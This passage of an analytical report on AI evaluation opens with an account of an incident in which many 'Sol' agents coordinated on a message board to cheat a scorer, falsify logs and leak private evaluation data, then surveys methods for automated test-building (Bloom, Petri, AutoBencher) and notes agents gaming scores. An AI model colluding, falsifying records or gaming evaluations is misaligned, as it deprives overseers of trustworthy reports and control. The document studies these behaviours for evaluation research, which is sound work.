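The earlier assessments had found some of this. OpenAI had described Sol as overly persistent and more willing than GPT-5.5 to circumvent restrictions. Its cheating was also known, as Transformer's headline *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* suggests. The system card was a good forecast of the direction of Sol's behaviour, since Sol's agents took part in the incident and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

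It missed the scale of what happened and the fact that agents acted together. OpenAI had found no new class of misaligned behaviour in Sol's simulated ChatGPT conversations, and had never seen Sol act as part of a broader misaligned plan. A coordinated campaign to fool a scorer looks much like such a plan. But a simulation that generates one agent's next reply could hardly have shown hundreds of agents finding one another and dividing up the work.

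The card had also reported that Sol and a smaller model couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. The incident doesn't clearly refute that, because the agents worked together. METR concluded that they had reached milestones that similar agents probably couldn't have reached alone. A capability test that runs one agent at a time therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what a large group can do.

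The comparison is only a partial check on prediction, because OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model, about the size of Sol, that the system card didn't cover. It would be unfair to judge the card by that model's behaviour, but it would also be wrong to reassure people with an assessment of Sol when OpenAI was running a riskier model internally.

Some of the missing evidence already existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. One internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI later examined the training records and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main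 model. Such records can serve as a check only if someone thinks to look for the behaviour.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but that monitoring wasn't running on these evaluations. The claim may also partly reflect hindsight, since OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitor it used for its investigation. A better test would be whether the monitoring catches the next unfamiliar behaviour.

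Auditing games would probably not have helped much with the Hugging Face attack, because none of AuditBench's 14 behaviours involves agents conspiring with one another. Even one of METR's investigators titled a personal account of the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The incident also gives evaluators less reason to trust logs. METR found clear signs that agents had falsified records of their own actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All the cases it noticed were small trials, and it couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. Evaluators who rely on a log to catch a false report need to keep that log where the model can't alter it.

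### Why an incident doesn't give a rate

Of the 1,200 agents that found the message board, 700 (58%) joined an attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the total is taken as 20,000, the share that joined falls to 3.5%. Neither figure measures a stable tendency to join, because the agents influenced one another, so their decisions were not independent. One agent paused over whether it should run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

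The situation was also unusual. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that some tasks were impossible by mistake, so the capability test also accidentally tested what agents do when they can't succeed honestly.

OpenAI has since built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can be more than 100 times lower when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, so there is no single rate to report, even for the same exercises.

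OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many serious flags as for Sol. This is useful evidence about ordinary coding work at OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether hundreds of copies of Astra, stuck on impossible tasks, would do the same thing again.

METR's investigation didn't cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. An incident shows that a behaviour occurs but not how often, because it doesn't include the runs in which nothing went wrong. The collection of agents' reports that users had challenged has the same limitation.

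## How models build tests for a behaviour that a person has named

The Hugging Face attack gave developers several new behaviours to test for, but writing a test by hand is slow. According to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), eight people spent about two person-years building BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. By 2023, Anthropic was using models to write multiple-choice tests in minutes, although people still had to check the questions.

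### The first large model-written tests

Anthropic published thousands of model-written questions with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022). One collection from that work has about 24,500 questions on 16 named tendencies, such as seeking power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest. Researchers gave the model a description of each tendency and some examples. The model then wrote questions with two possible answers each, and a separate model call labelled the answer that showed the tendency. Crowd workers spot-checked the results.

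One test question is whether the AI will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without people double-checking it. A model that picks "Of course, let's start doing that today" counts as inclined to seek power. The test measures how a model answers questions about itself, which may differ from what it does when it has code to check.

The 2024 project *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* compared human-written and model-written questions about the same tendencies. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all 16 tendencies, the average gap between the two sets was 23 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

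Both sets of questions contained errors, and a judge model rated the model-written ones slightly higher than the human-written ones (8.1 out of 10, against 7.2), so the human-written set can't be assumed to be more reliable. The gap between the two sets' results shrank to 2 or 3 points when a newer model rewrote the questions, but only after the researchers told it which topics the human writers had covered. Much of the original disagreement therefore probably came from the choice of situations to ask about, which the name of a tendency doesn't specify.

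The project also proposed a quick check for broken questions: asking a model for the most power-seeking answer and then for the least. If the answer doesn't change, the question is probably confusing or mislabelled, or models always refuse it. This check wouldn't catch a question that is clear but tests for the wrong thing.

### Test-writing as an optimisation problem

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person chooses a field, such as history, and states what a good test set should have. A model then proposes topics, writes questions on each and revises its proposals based on the results.

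For each topic, let $v$ be the list of existing models' accuracies on its questions, and $\hat{v}$ the accuracies one would predict from those models' results on older tests. Li and colleagues define three desirable properties:

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \max(v)$$

$$\text{separability} = \text{mean}\,\big|v - \text{mean}(v)\big|$$

$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \text{rank correlation}(\hat{v}, v)$$

A topic is difficult if even the best model makes many errors, separable if the models' scores are far apart, and novel if it ranks models in an unexpected order. The search looks for the topic that maximises

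$$J = \text{novelty} + \text{difficulty} + 10 \times \text{separability}$$

The factor of 10 puts the three terms on a similar scale. A topic must also be important enough to test, which for factual subjects means its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

In this invented example, older tests predict that four models will finish in the order W, X, Y, Z:

| | W | X | Y | Z | Difficulty | Separability | Novelty | J |
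|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Topic B | 60% | 40% | 55% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.60 |

Topic B wins on every term. It is harder, it spreads the models out, and it reverses the order of X and Y.

Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to write the tests. In each of eight rounds, it proposed five topics and wrote 50 questions on each, and another model answered them. GPT-4 received that model's accuracy on every earlier topic before proposing more. If the model had scored 93% on figures of the industrial revolution and 70% on the history of science, GPT-4 could propose topics closer to the history of science. The researchers applied the full formula only at the end, because running every model on every topic during the search would have cost more. A run cost about $15.

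They report that models made 22% more errors on the resulting sets than on human-written benchmarks, and that the improvements held in every field. Their results table doesn't fully support the second claim. In the table, the multilingual set is much easier than the human-written one, with the best model failing 11.3% of questions instead of 60.6%, and the mathematics set is worse at separating models.

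Some topics exposed surprising weaknesses. On Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, Gemini Pro fell from an average rank of 6 on economics tests to 16, while the small model OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8 to 2. But with 50 questions per topic, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of the 40 topics will produce odd rankings by chance, and the formula gives higher scores to topics with odd rankings. The system writes a larger set of questions on the highest-scoring topic, and anyone using it should check that the unexpected ranking also appears on that larger set.

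Like any filter for difficulty, the formula tends to select questions with wrong answer keys, which can also disturb the ranking. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the questions overall and 7.2% of the science questions. The best model failed 47.5% of the science questions, so wrong keys could explain at most about a seventh of its failures there.

Checking the answers still misses some mistakes. For the topic "Probability of two dependent events", one of the published examples is a question about the chance of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails on a coin. The answer given, 0.08333, is right, but the events are independent. A test made of such questions would measure the wrong skill even if every answer in its key were correct.

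Li and colleagues used the same search, with a different formula, to find harmful requests that models fail to refuse. Models complied with 38% of the requests it found, compared with 28% for HarmBench, a human-built set. The requests needed no answer key because the right response was always to refuse. Human reviewers agreed that 98.4% of them were harmful. This makes refusal one of the easiest tendencies to write tests for automatically. The reporting test is harder to write because the right closing message depends on what happened during the repair.

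### Questions the writer could not have answered

A model that writes questions from memory can't reliably write ones that are too hard for it, because it would get the answers wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that questions written this way can't be used to evaluate a stronger model. Their method, AutoBencher, gives the model writing the questions something that the tested model doesn't have. For history, GPT-4 read a Wikipedia article while it wrote the questions, and the tested models had to answer without it. For mathematics, GPT-4 wrote a program that calculated the answer, and the tested models couldn't run programs. ChatGPT scored over 97% on an earlier test that a model had written from memory, but around 60% on AutoBencher's questions.

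The writer can also gain an advantage by starting from the answer. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but factoring the product is hard, so a model can set a factoring problem that it couldn't solve itself. For the repair test, a model could take a working program, delete the line that updates the delivery charge and describe the resulting complaint. It would know the repair without having to find the bug.

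*Firefly* (2026) applies this idea to tests of how well models use online tools. Its system starts from a record of tool calls and their results, picks some of the results as the answer, and has a model write a task that leads to them. The answer is known to be reachable because the tools have already produced it.

An advantage in information disappears if the tested model has the same information. AutoBencher's questions about Wikipedia articles, for example, would be far easier for a current agent that can search the web. *ToolGate* (2026), by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, assumes that models will have tools and generates scientific questions that require specialist software. A script must use the software to reproduce the proposed answer, and the system rejects any question that models can answer without the software. The remaining questions may still be easy for a model that knows how to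 run it.

The extra information can also make a question obscure without making it demanding. One AutoBencher question is how far the ratio of two carbon isotopes in buried sediment falls below normal. A model that gets it wrong hasn't memorised the number, so a developer learns little from the error about the model's ability to reason about geology.

Working backwards helps only when the answer is easier to construct than to find. To write the answer key for the tax question about Anna's flat, a model would have to notice the August 2027 deadline, which is the same insight the question tests. Bugs that a model plants may also be simpler than those programmers create by accident. The limit on how difficult a model can make its own tests therefore still applies to much professional work, where recognising a good answer takes almost as much skill as writing one.

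### How many generated tasks survive checking

The share of model-written tasks that passed review varies widely across papers from 2026, largely because the papers checked different things. *SkillGenBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can extract reusable procedures from source material, reports a manual inspection of 678 generated tasks that had already passed automatic checks for difficulty and stability. *CreativeBench* (2026) had three experts judge a random sample of 300 finished problems. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes agents that build software engineering benchmarks from a written specification, and it mainly checked whether existing programs could run on the resulting benchmarks.

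| Tasks | Check | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillGenBench* | Researchers' review of every candidate, on five criteria | 27.6% |
| *Firefly* | Judge model, on five criteria | About half |
| *CreativeBench* | Experts' review of a sample of the finished set | 89.1% |
| Bouzenia and Pradel | Whether existing techniques could run on the task from start to finish | 96% |

The 27.6% is the best guide to how much material a careful builder should expect to reject, although the researchers sent some of the rejected tasks back for repair. The 89.1% describes what was left after filtering, which still included invalid problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about half of the CreativeBench problems, so if it failed all the invalid ones, they would account for more than a fifth of its failures. The 96% covers only whether the tasks run, and Bouzenia and Pradel say other aspects of validity still need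 checking.

Generating tasks is so cheap that checking them becomes the main expense. Bouzenia and Pradel's system took 36 minutes and $0.79 per task. At SkillGenBench's acceptance rate, a reviewer must review 3.6 candidate tasks for each one kept. If each takes half an hour and the reviewer earns $100 an hour, review costs about $180 per accepted task.

Models can do some of the checking. In *EvoProbe* (2026), agents write cybersecurity tasks after studying 17 examples from an existing benchmark. When a model fails a task, other agents read the record of its attempt and the simulated service's code to decide whether the task was broken or the model wasn't good enough. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses models to look for defects in published benchmarks, and the makers of one benchmark confirmed 12 defects that the models had reported.

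Another way to filter tasks is by how models score on them. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes an agent that builds coding benchmarks from a software team's own past changes. The agent accepts a benchmark only if a clearly stronger model passes more tasks than a weaker one, and otherwise revises it and tries again. The researchers acknowledge that a benchmark could pass because it suits the quirks of those particular models, so they also used expert review and further runs outside the original sample.

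AutoBencher's novelty term instead favours tests that upset the expected ranking of models. A test that has to confirm the ranking can't show that it is wrong. But a test that upsets it may reveal a real weakness or just contain bad questions, and someone has to read the tasks to find out which, because the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

### How Bloom turns a description into a test

A tendency such as flattery or sabotage often appears only over several messages, so a test for it needs more than a single question and answer. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic for building such tests. A person writes a "seed" file that describes the behaviour and sets options such as which models to use. They can also add example conversations. For the reporting test, the description might be "tells the user that a repair worked after seeing it fail".

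Bloom begins with an understanding stage, in which a model reads the seed and explains how the behaviour might arise and why it matters. Later stages reuse this explanation, which keeps the models focused and makes them less likely to refuse requests such as writing a scene that tempts another model to lie.

In the ideation stage, a model invents detailed scenarios, such as one in which a shop owner has promised customers a fix by the evening. Each scenario includes a simulated user, instructions for the model under test and an example of how it might misbehave. A diversity setting controls how much the scenarios differ. At 0.2, for example, a set of 50 consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each.

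The rollout stage plays out the scenarios. A simulating model writes the user's messages and makes up the output of any tools. If the model under test runs the software tests, the simulating model writes the results. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the number of turns reaches a limit.

In the judgment stage, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour. Bloom's main result, the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The judge can also rate other qualities, such as how realistic the scenario was. Another model summarises the whole set of conversations.

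Making up the tool output helps with the reporting test, because if the simulator writes that two tests failed, the judge can mark a report of success as false. But no real program exists, so Bloom couldn't run the repair test. Gupta and colleagues say Bloom is poorly suited to checking whether code works or whether a model has really completed a task. The simulator is also meant to bring out the behaviour, so the elicitation rate doesn't estimate how often users will encounter it.

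Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and going along with a user's delusions. Designing and generating the tests took only a few days. The tests for another of the four, "instructed long-horizon sabotage", measure whether a model can and will carry out a secret harmful task when ordered to. They provide little evidence about whether the model would sabotage anything unprompted.

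### What Bloom's checks support

To check Bloom against known behaviours, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten unusual habits, one at a time. They compared each altered model with the same model without the prompt, using 50 conversations for each version. Bloom clearly separated the two for every habit except self-promotion. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so Bloom's result may well have been correct.

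This was a fairly easy test. The system prompts used the same descriptions as Bloom's seeds, so the planted habit always matched the definition Bloom was looking for. A natural tendency may not match any description so closely. It also takes less precision to distinguish a model that was ordered to flatter people from one that wasn't than to detect whether a new version flatters people slightly more than the last.

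To compare the judge with people, the researchers then labelled 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92.

A rank correlation shows that the judge puts conversations in roughly the right order, but the elicitation rate depends on the scores themselves. A judge that added two points to every score would keep the same order but turn every 5 into a 7, which Bloom counts as misbehaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed best at the extremes. This supports the judge's scores more strongly in clear cases than in those near the cut-off.

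While developing Bloom, the researchers repeatedly rewrote the judge's prompts to fix mistakes that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 made. They acknowledge that this probably helped these two models rank highest. They labelled the 40 conversations only after finishing the prompts, so the 0.86 isn't simply a score on the material used for tuning. But it doesn't show that Opus 4.1 is inherently the better judge, and a developer who switches to another judge model may have to tune the prompts again.

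Bloom also reproduced the ranking of four Claude models by self-preferential bias in Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5. This bias is a model's tendency to favour an option because it is linked to the model itself. A random order would match the ranking one time in 24. However, the researchers had given Bloom four example conversations that copied the earlier test's design, so the result was closer to a repeat of that test than to independent confirmation.

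Parts of the ranking also changed with Bloom's settings. Gupta and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every setting gives the same order and 0 when the orders have nothing in common. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversations, and only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the model running the test could do. The last value is not reliably better than chance. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every setting, which is good evidence for its position, but the other three models changed places, so the evidence for their order is weak.

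The choice of model to write the scenarios also mattered. When the researchers asked for questions that would reveal political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did. Two developers who started from the same description but used different models to write the scenarios could therefore reach different conclusions about the same target model.

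Running the same scenarios with different simulators also changed the scores. One planted habit was to become increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. With most simulators, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one on the 10-point scale, but it scored only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 was the simulator. Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the seed, which records these choices, with every result.

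### An agent that builds the whole evaluation

Bloom follows four fixed stages. In July 2025, Anthropic had tried a looser approach, in which an agent received a description of a behaviour and then designed, programmed, ran and analysed a test by itself. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that in 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, there were five runs for each of ten planted behaviours, so about 44 of 50 runs succeeded.

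The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. VentureBeat names three: self-promotion, deliberately poor work on safety research, and writing code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. If all six failures involved these three, the agent succeeded in 9 of 15 runs on them and in every run on the other seven. The 88% average would then be misleading for developers, who need the most help with behaviours that are hard to notice.

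Bloom was tested on the same ten habits and missed only self-promotion. That suggests some progress in five months, though the two experiments used different set-ups. It also suggests that the agent may have had trouble with self-promotion partly because both models it was comparing promoted themselves, which would leave a test unable to separate them.

Anthropic summarised the 88% by saying that the tests "measure what they're supposed to". The tests' ability to separate the models is good evidence of that, but not proof. A model told to flatter users may also write longer answers, so a badly designed test that counted words could still tell it from an ordinary model. That test would then count long answers from a new model as flattery. Reading the agent's code would reveal the mistake, as would running the test on a model that gives long but frank answers.

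### Rubrics written by models

A person who names a behaviour also has to define what counts as an instance of it, and models can draft that definition too. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) describes GER-Eval, an experiment in which five models wrote and then applied their own rubrics for judging text. The texts came from four datasets that people had already scored, including everyday conversations and summaries of biomedical papers.

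The models' rubrics looked sensible. Each model wrote about five to eight criteria per dataset, such as coherence or relevance. Depending on the model and the prompt, 59% to 94% of a model's distinct criteria matched ones that people had used.

The models found applying rubrics harder, particularly on biomedical text. When Siro and colleagues gave them the human rubrics, the models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.82 for conversations and at -0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries.

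Models also didn't always apply a rubric written by another model in the same way. Siro and colleagues measured the agreement between models using the same criterion, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on a coherence criterion written by Llama 3.3 was 0.79 for conversations but 0.05 for biomedical summaries. Agreement on Llama's accuracy criterion for those summaries was 0.07.

Siro and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a lack of factual and specialist knowledge. That fits the result for accuracy, but coherence isn't mainly a question of fact, and people scored the biomedical summaries on readability, coherence, redundancy and informativeness. Long, technical text may have made every criterion harder to apply. The models, which included GPT-4o, are much weaker than the best current models, so the exact figures may be out of date.

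The experiment is still a reason for caution with the reporting test. To score a closing message for honesty, a judge model must check it against the technical record of a repair, which is more like a biomedical paper than small talk. Two judge models could both accept the criterion "the report is accurate" and still disagree about most of the reports, so a developer should compare their scores with human labels specifically on coding transcripts.

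Models may also invent scoring rules. For *AGC-Bench* (2026), agents converted published creativity tests into a common format. A review of 155 attempts found that the most common failure was made-up scoring logic, which occurred when the original paper described its scoring vaguely. The researchers now require the agent to cite a source for each scoring function, and a person reviews every converted test. A new test has no earlier paper to cite, so someone has to decide whether its scoring rule is right.

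### What still needs a person

Models can now propose topics, write scenarios and tasks, simulate users, run the conversations, score them and draft a report. They can also produce an answer key when the answers come from a program or a source document. People still choose the behaviour, define it precisely enough to score, supply or check the labels used to calibrate the judge, and decide whether the test supports their claim.

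*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) separates deciding what to measure from deciding how to measure it, and varies how much of each a person does. In one setting, the person states their intent in a single sentence. In another, they write a full task specification and choose the source material. In a third, they also give feedback while the agent works.

When a developer describes a behaviour in one sentence, the model building the test has to fill in much of the definition. Given the request "Test whether coding agents report failures honestly", it has to decide whether leaving out a failed test counts as dishonest, and whether the agent must have seen the failure. If nobody notices these choices, the test may precisely measure a different behaviour from the one the developer meant.

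*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) shows how much human work a careful project still involves. It tests whether agents damage correct work when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. Claude Fable 5 drafted the ideas, built the tasks and reviewed them, in separate sessions. People approved each idea before the model built it, and two human reviewers inspected every finished pair of tasks. Although the reviewers knew exactly what the test was for, they didn't always agree on whether a pair was good enough to release. They agreed in 340 of 365 cases (93.2%), but the paper's Cohen's kappa of 0.64, which corrects for chance agreement, implies that reviewers giving verdicts at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 81% of the time.

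Expert review can also miss mistakes. BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, was independently reviewed before publication, but when other experts later reviewed 50 of its tasks, they revised the question, the answer or both in 17. A model that finds such mistakes first would save experts a lot of time, and each mistake it reports is easy to check. Mistakes the model misses are harder to detect, so a developer who replaces the experts with the model needs another way to find them.

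Human experience also helps catch mistakes that nobody thought to put on a checklist. Some of Anthropic's models once had a bias score of zero on BBQ because they weren't answering the questions. The score looked like good news until one of the test's creators, who worked at the company, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering at all.

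## Whether models can invent evaluations worth running

Every test in the previous section started from a behaviour that a person had specified. Choosing the behaviour is a separate task, and how well models do it depends on how much of the evaluation has to be new.

| What is new | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Items for an existing test | Another bug that the model can't repair, followed by the same request for a report |
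| Scenarios for a named behaviour | The shop's owner has already told customers that the problem is fixed |
| A behaviour or ability to measure | Whether agents falsify the logs that evaluators use to check their reports |
| A method of measurement | The realism win rate, which doesn't depend on what the model under test writes |

Models already write items and scenarios in large numbers, though people still have to check them. Inventing new behaviours to test, or new methods for testing, is harder because there is no description to start from. A scenario written for one behaviour sometimes reveals another that nobody was looking for, so the boundary between the two kinds of work isn't sharp.

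### When an idea is worth checking

An idea for an evaluation is useful if it is valid, no existing test measures the same thing, someone can build it with the money and access they have, and the result could change a decision or a forecast. Models reliably invent useful evaluations if their ideas meet all four conditions often enough to justify the effort of checking them.

Let $q$ be the share of ideas that meet all four conditions, $g$ the cost of generating one idea and $c$ the cost of checking it. Then

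$$\text{cost per useful idea} = \frac{g + c}{q}$$

Suppose generating an idea costs almost nothing, but an expert needs five hours at $150 an hour to check it. Each useful idea then costs $2,500 if 30% of the ideas are useful, or $15,000 if only 5% are. A rate that low wouldn't be surprising, because an idea with an independent, even chance of meeting each of the four conditions would meet them all only about 6% of the time.

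Five hours is also optimistic, because establishing that a test is valid usually requires building it, whereas an expert can often tell from a written proposal whether an idea is new.

### Searching for behaviours that nobody has named

Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, automates much of the work that remains once a researcher has an idea for an evaluation. The researcher writes a "seed instruction", a few sentences that describe a situation and what to look for. The auditor model plays out the situation and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 qualities by default. Some are broad, such as whether the transcript needs attention, so a transcript can score highly for something the researcher never asked about.

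The ideas themselves came from people. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes models as poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions from scratch, but good at turning one seed into a set of variants. Building a test of whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning had taken more than an afternoon by hand, and rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the time Petri saved, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to build the second time.

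In one of Petri's case studies, the tool turned up a surprising behaviour and people designed a control that helped to explain it. In some simulations, models discovered wrongdoing at a fictional company and reported it to outsiders. The researchers read the transcripts, guessed at four possible causes and designed a version of the test for each. In one version, the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean, and its documents said this was safe. Models still sometimes tried to report it, though less often, which suggests that they were partly responding to the story's narrative pattern.

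By January 2026, Petri had 70 more seeds, and people still came up with the ideas for them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that when developing seeds, the team spent most of its time listing possible behaviours and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. The new seeds covered collusion between agents, so people had named the general behaviour six months before the Hugging Face attack. However, a simulated conversation with one target model is very different from 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

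Petri 3.0 came out in May, when Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The main changes Anthropic lists are a clean separation between the auditor and the target, an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and software, and a link to Bloom for studying a chosen behaviour in depth. These changes make it easier to test an idea for an evaluation, but they don't produce the idea.

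A later project shows the same division of labour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), researchers thought of scenarios in which an agent's failure would do harm, ran them through Petri and read the transcripts themselves. They revised the scenarios using only some of the models, and warn that this affects the results. A low rate of misbehaviour may mean that a model is better behaved, or that the researchers did not find the version of the scenario that would have led it to misbehave.

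Anthropic had already tried a more open-ended search for its audit of Claude Opus 4. It built a red-teaming agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel, trying to provoke bad behaviour without being told which behaviours to look for. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. With ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the discovery rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

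To get that result, the agent produced many potentially worrying transcripts that a person then had to review. Reviewing them is easier in a trial, where the organisers can recognise the behaviours they planted, than in a real audit of a new model, where the auditor has no list of behaviours to check against.

The agent also found behaviours that nobody had planted. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other for long enough, they very often began expressing what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". Automated search can find behaviours that few people would have thought to test for, though a person still has to define them before anyone can measure them.

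### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

The largest studies of whether models have good ideas concern research projects in general. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared project proposals written by 49 language processing researchers with proposals on the same topics written by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. The 79 reviewers, who didn't know which were which, rated the model's ideas significantly more novel. They rated them slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm that difference.

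The model generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 5% remained after near-duplicates were removed. That still left around 200 per topic, so the repetition wasted computing time more than it limited the choice. But it means that the number of ideas a model generates is a poor guide to how widely it has searched.

The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas worked. 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, which took 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed the idea. All scores are out of 10.

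| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Their final scores were lower, but with only 43 projects, the difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the model's ideas lost their early advantage, but it doesn't show that they were worse.

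Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and the projects were mostly about ways of prompting language models, so current models might do better at proposing evaluations. The weak correlation between an idea's scores before and after it was carried out will probably hold up better. It suggests that a proposed evaluation is hard to judge on paper, because some problems only appear when it is run, such as a scenario that confuses the model or two judges who disagree about half the transcripts.

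Models might help by filtering ideas, but they are unreliable judges of novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 research ideas that experts had already assessed. The models' reasoning was often similar to the experts', but their verdicts were still inaccurate.

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), an expert compared 30 model-generated ideas with ideas that the researchers had validated as novel, one pair at a time. The expert preferred the validated idea every time and considered none of the generated ones novel. The best model judge had chosen wrongly in 25 of the pairs, but the researchers had picked those 25 for that reason, so they don't indicate its normal error rate. One expert's opinion of ideas from a simple prompt doesn't show what a more elaborate system could produce, but it does show that the judge's mistakes were more than differences in taste.

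### Improving a score and designing one

Models have a much stronger record when someone gives them a score to improve. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The score measures how much of the gap between the two the training closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

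If the weak model gets 60% right, a strong model trained on correct labels would get 80%, and the new method gets 75%, the score is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to raise the score that the researchers hadn't anticipated. There was no limit on submissions, so an agent could learn the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. In the mathematics task, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In the programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary.

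The researchers had worked hard to prevent such shortcuts, for example by balancing correct and incorrect answers at every level of difficulty in the programming task. Even so, only one of their three tasks held up well enough to use as the main target. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. When they tried one of the best methods in Anthropic's training of Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

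In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) applied the approach to ten problems, including deception and flattery. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for small models, trying to improve their scores on three to five benchmarks per problem. The overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing two benchmarks and ignoring a third. If a method closed 60%, 60% and 0% of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

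For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on the work. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. The agents could try a method, see the score and improve it, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. For three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The agents also had more chances to get a lucky score, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of 3 points, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than average, compared with about 3 points for the luckiest of four human ideas. Chen and colleagues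 acknowledge that the researchers couldn't test their ideas and that luck played a role, and say this isn't a direct comparison.

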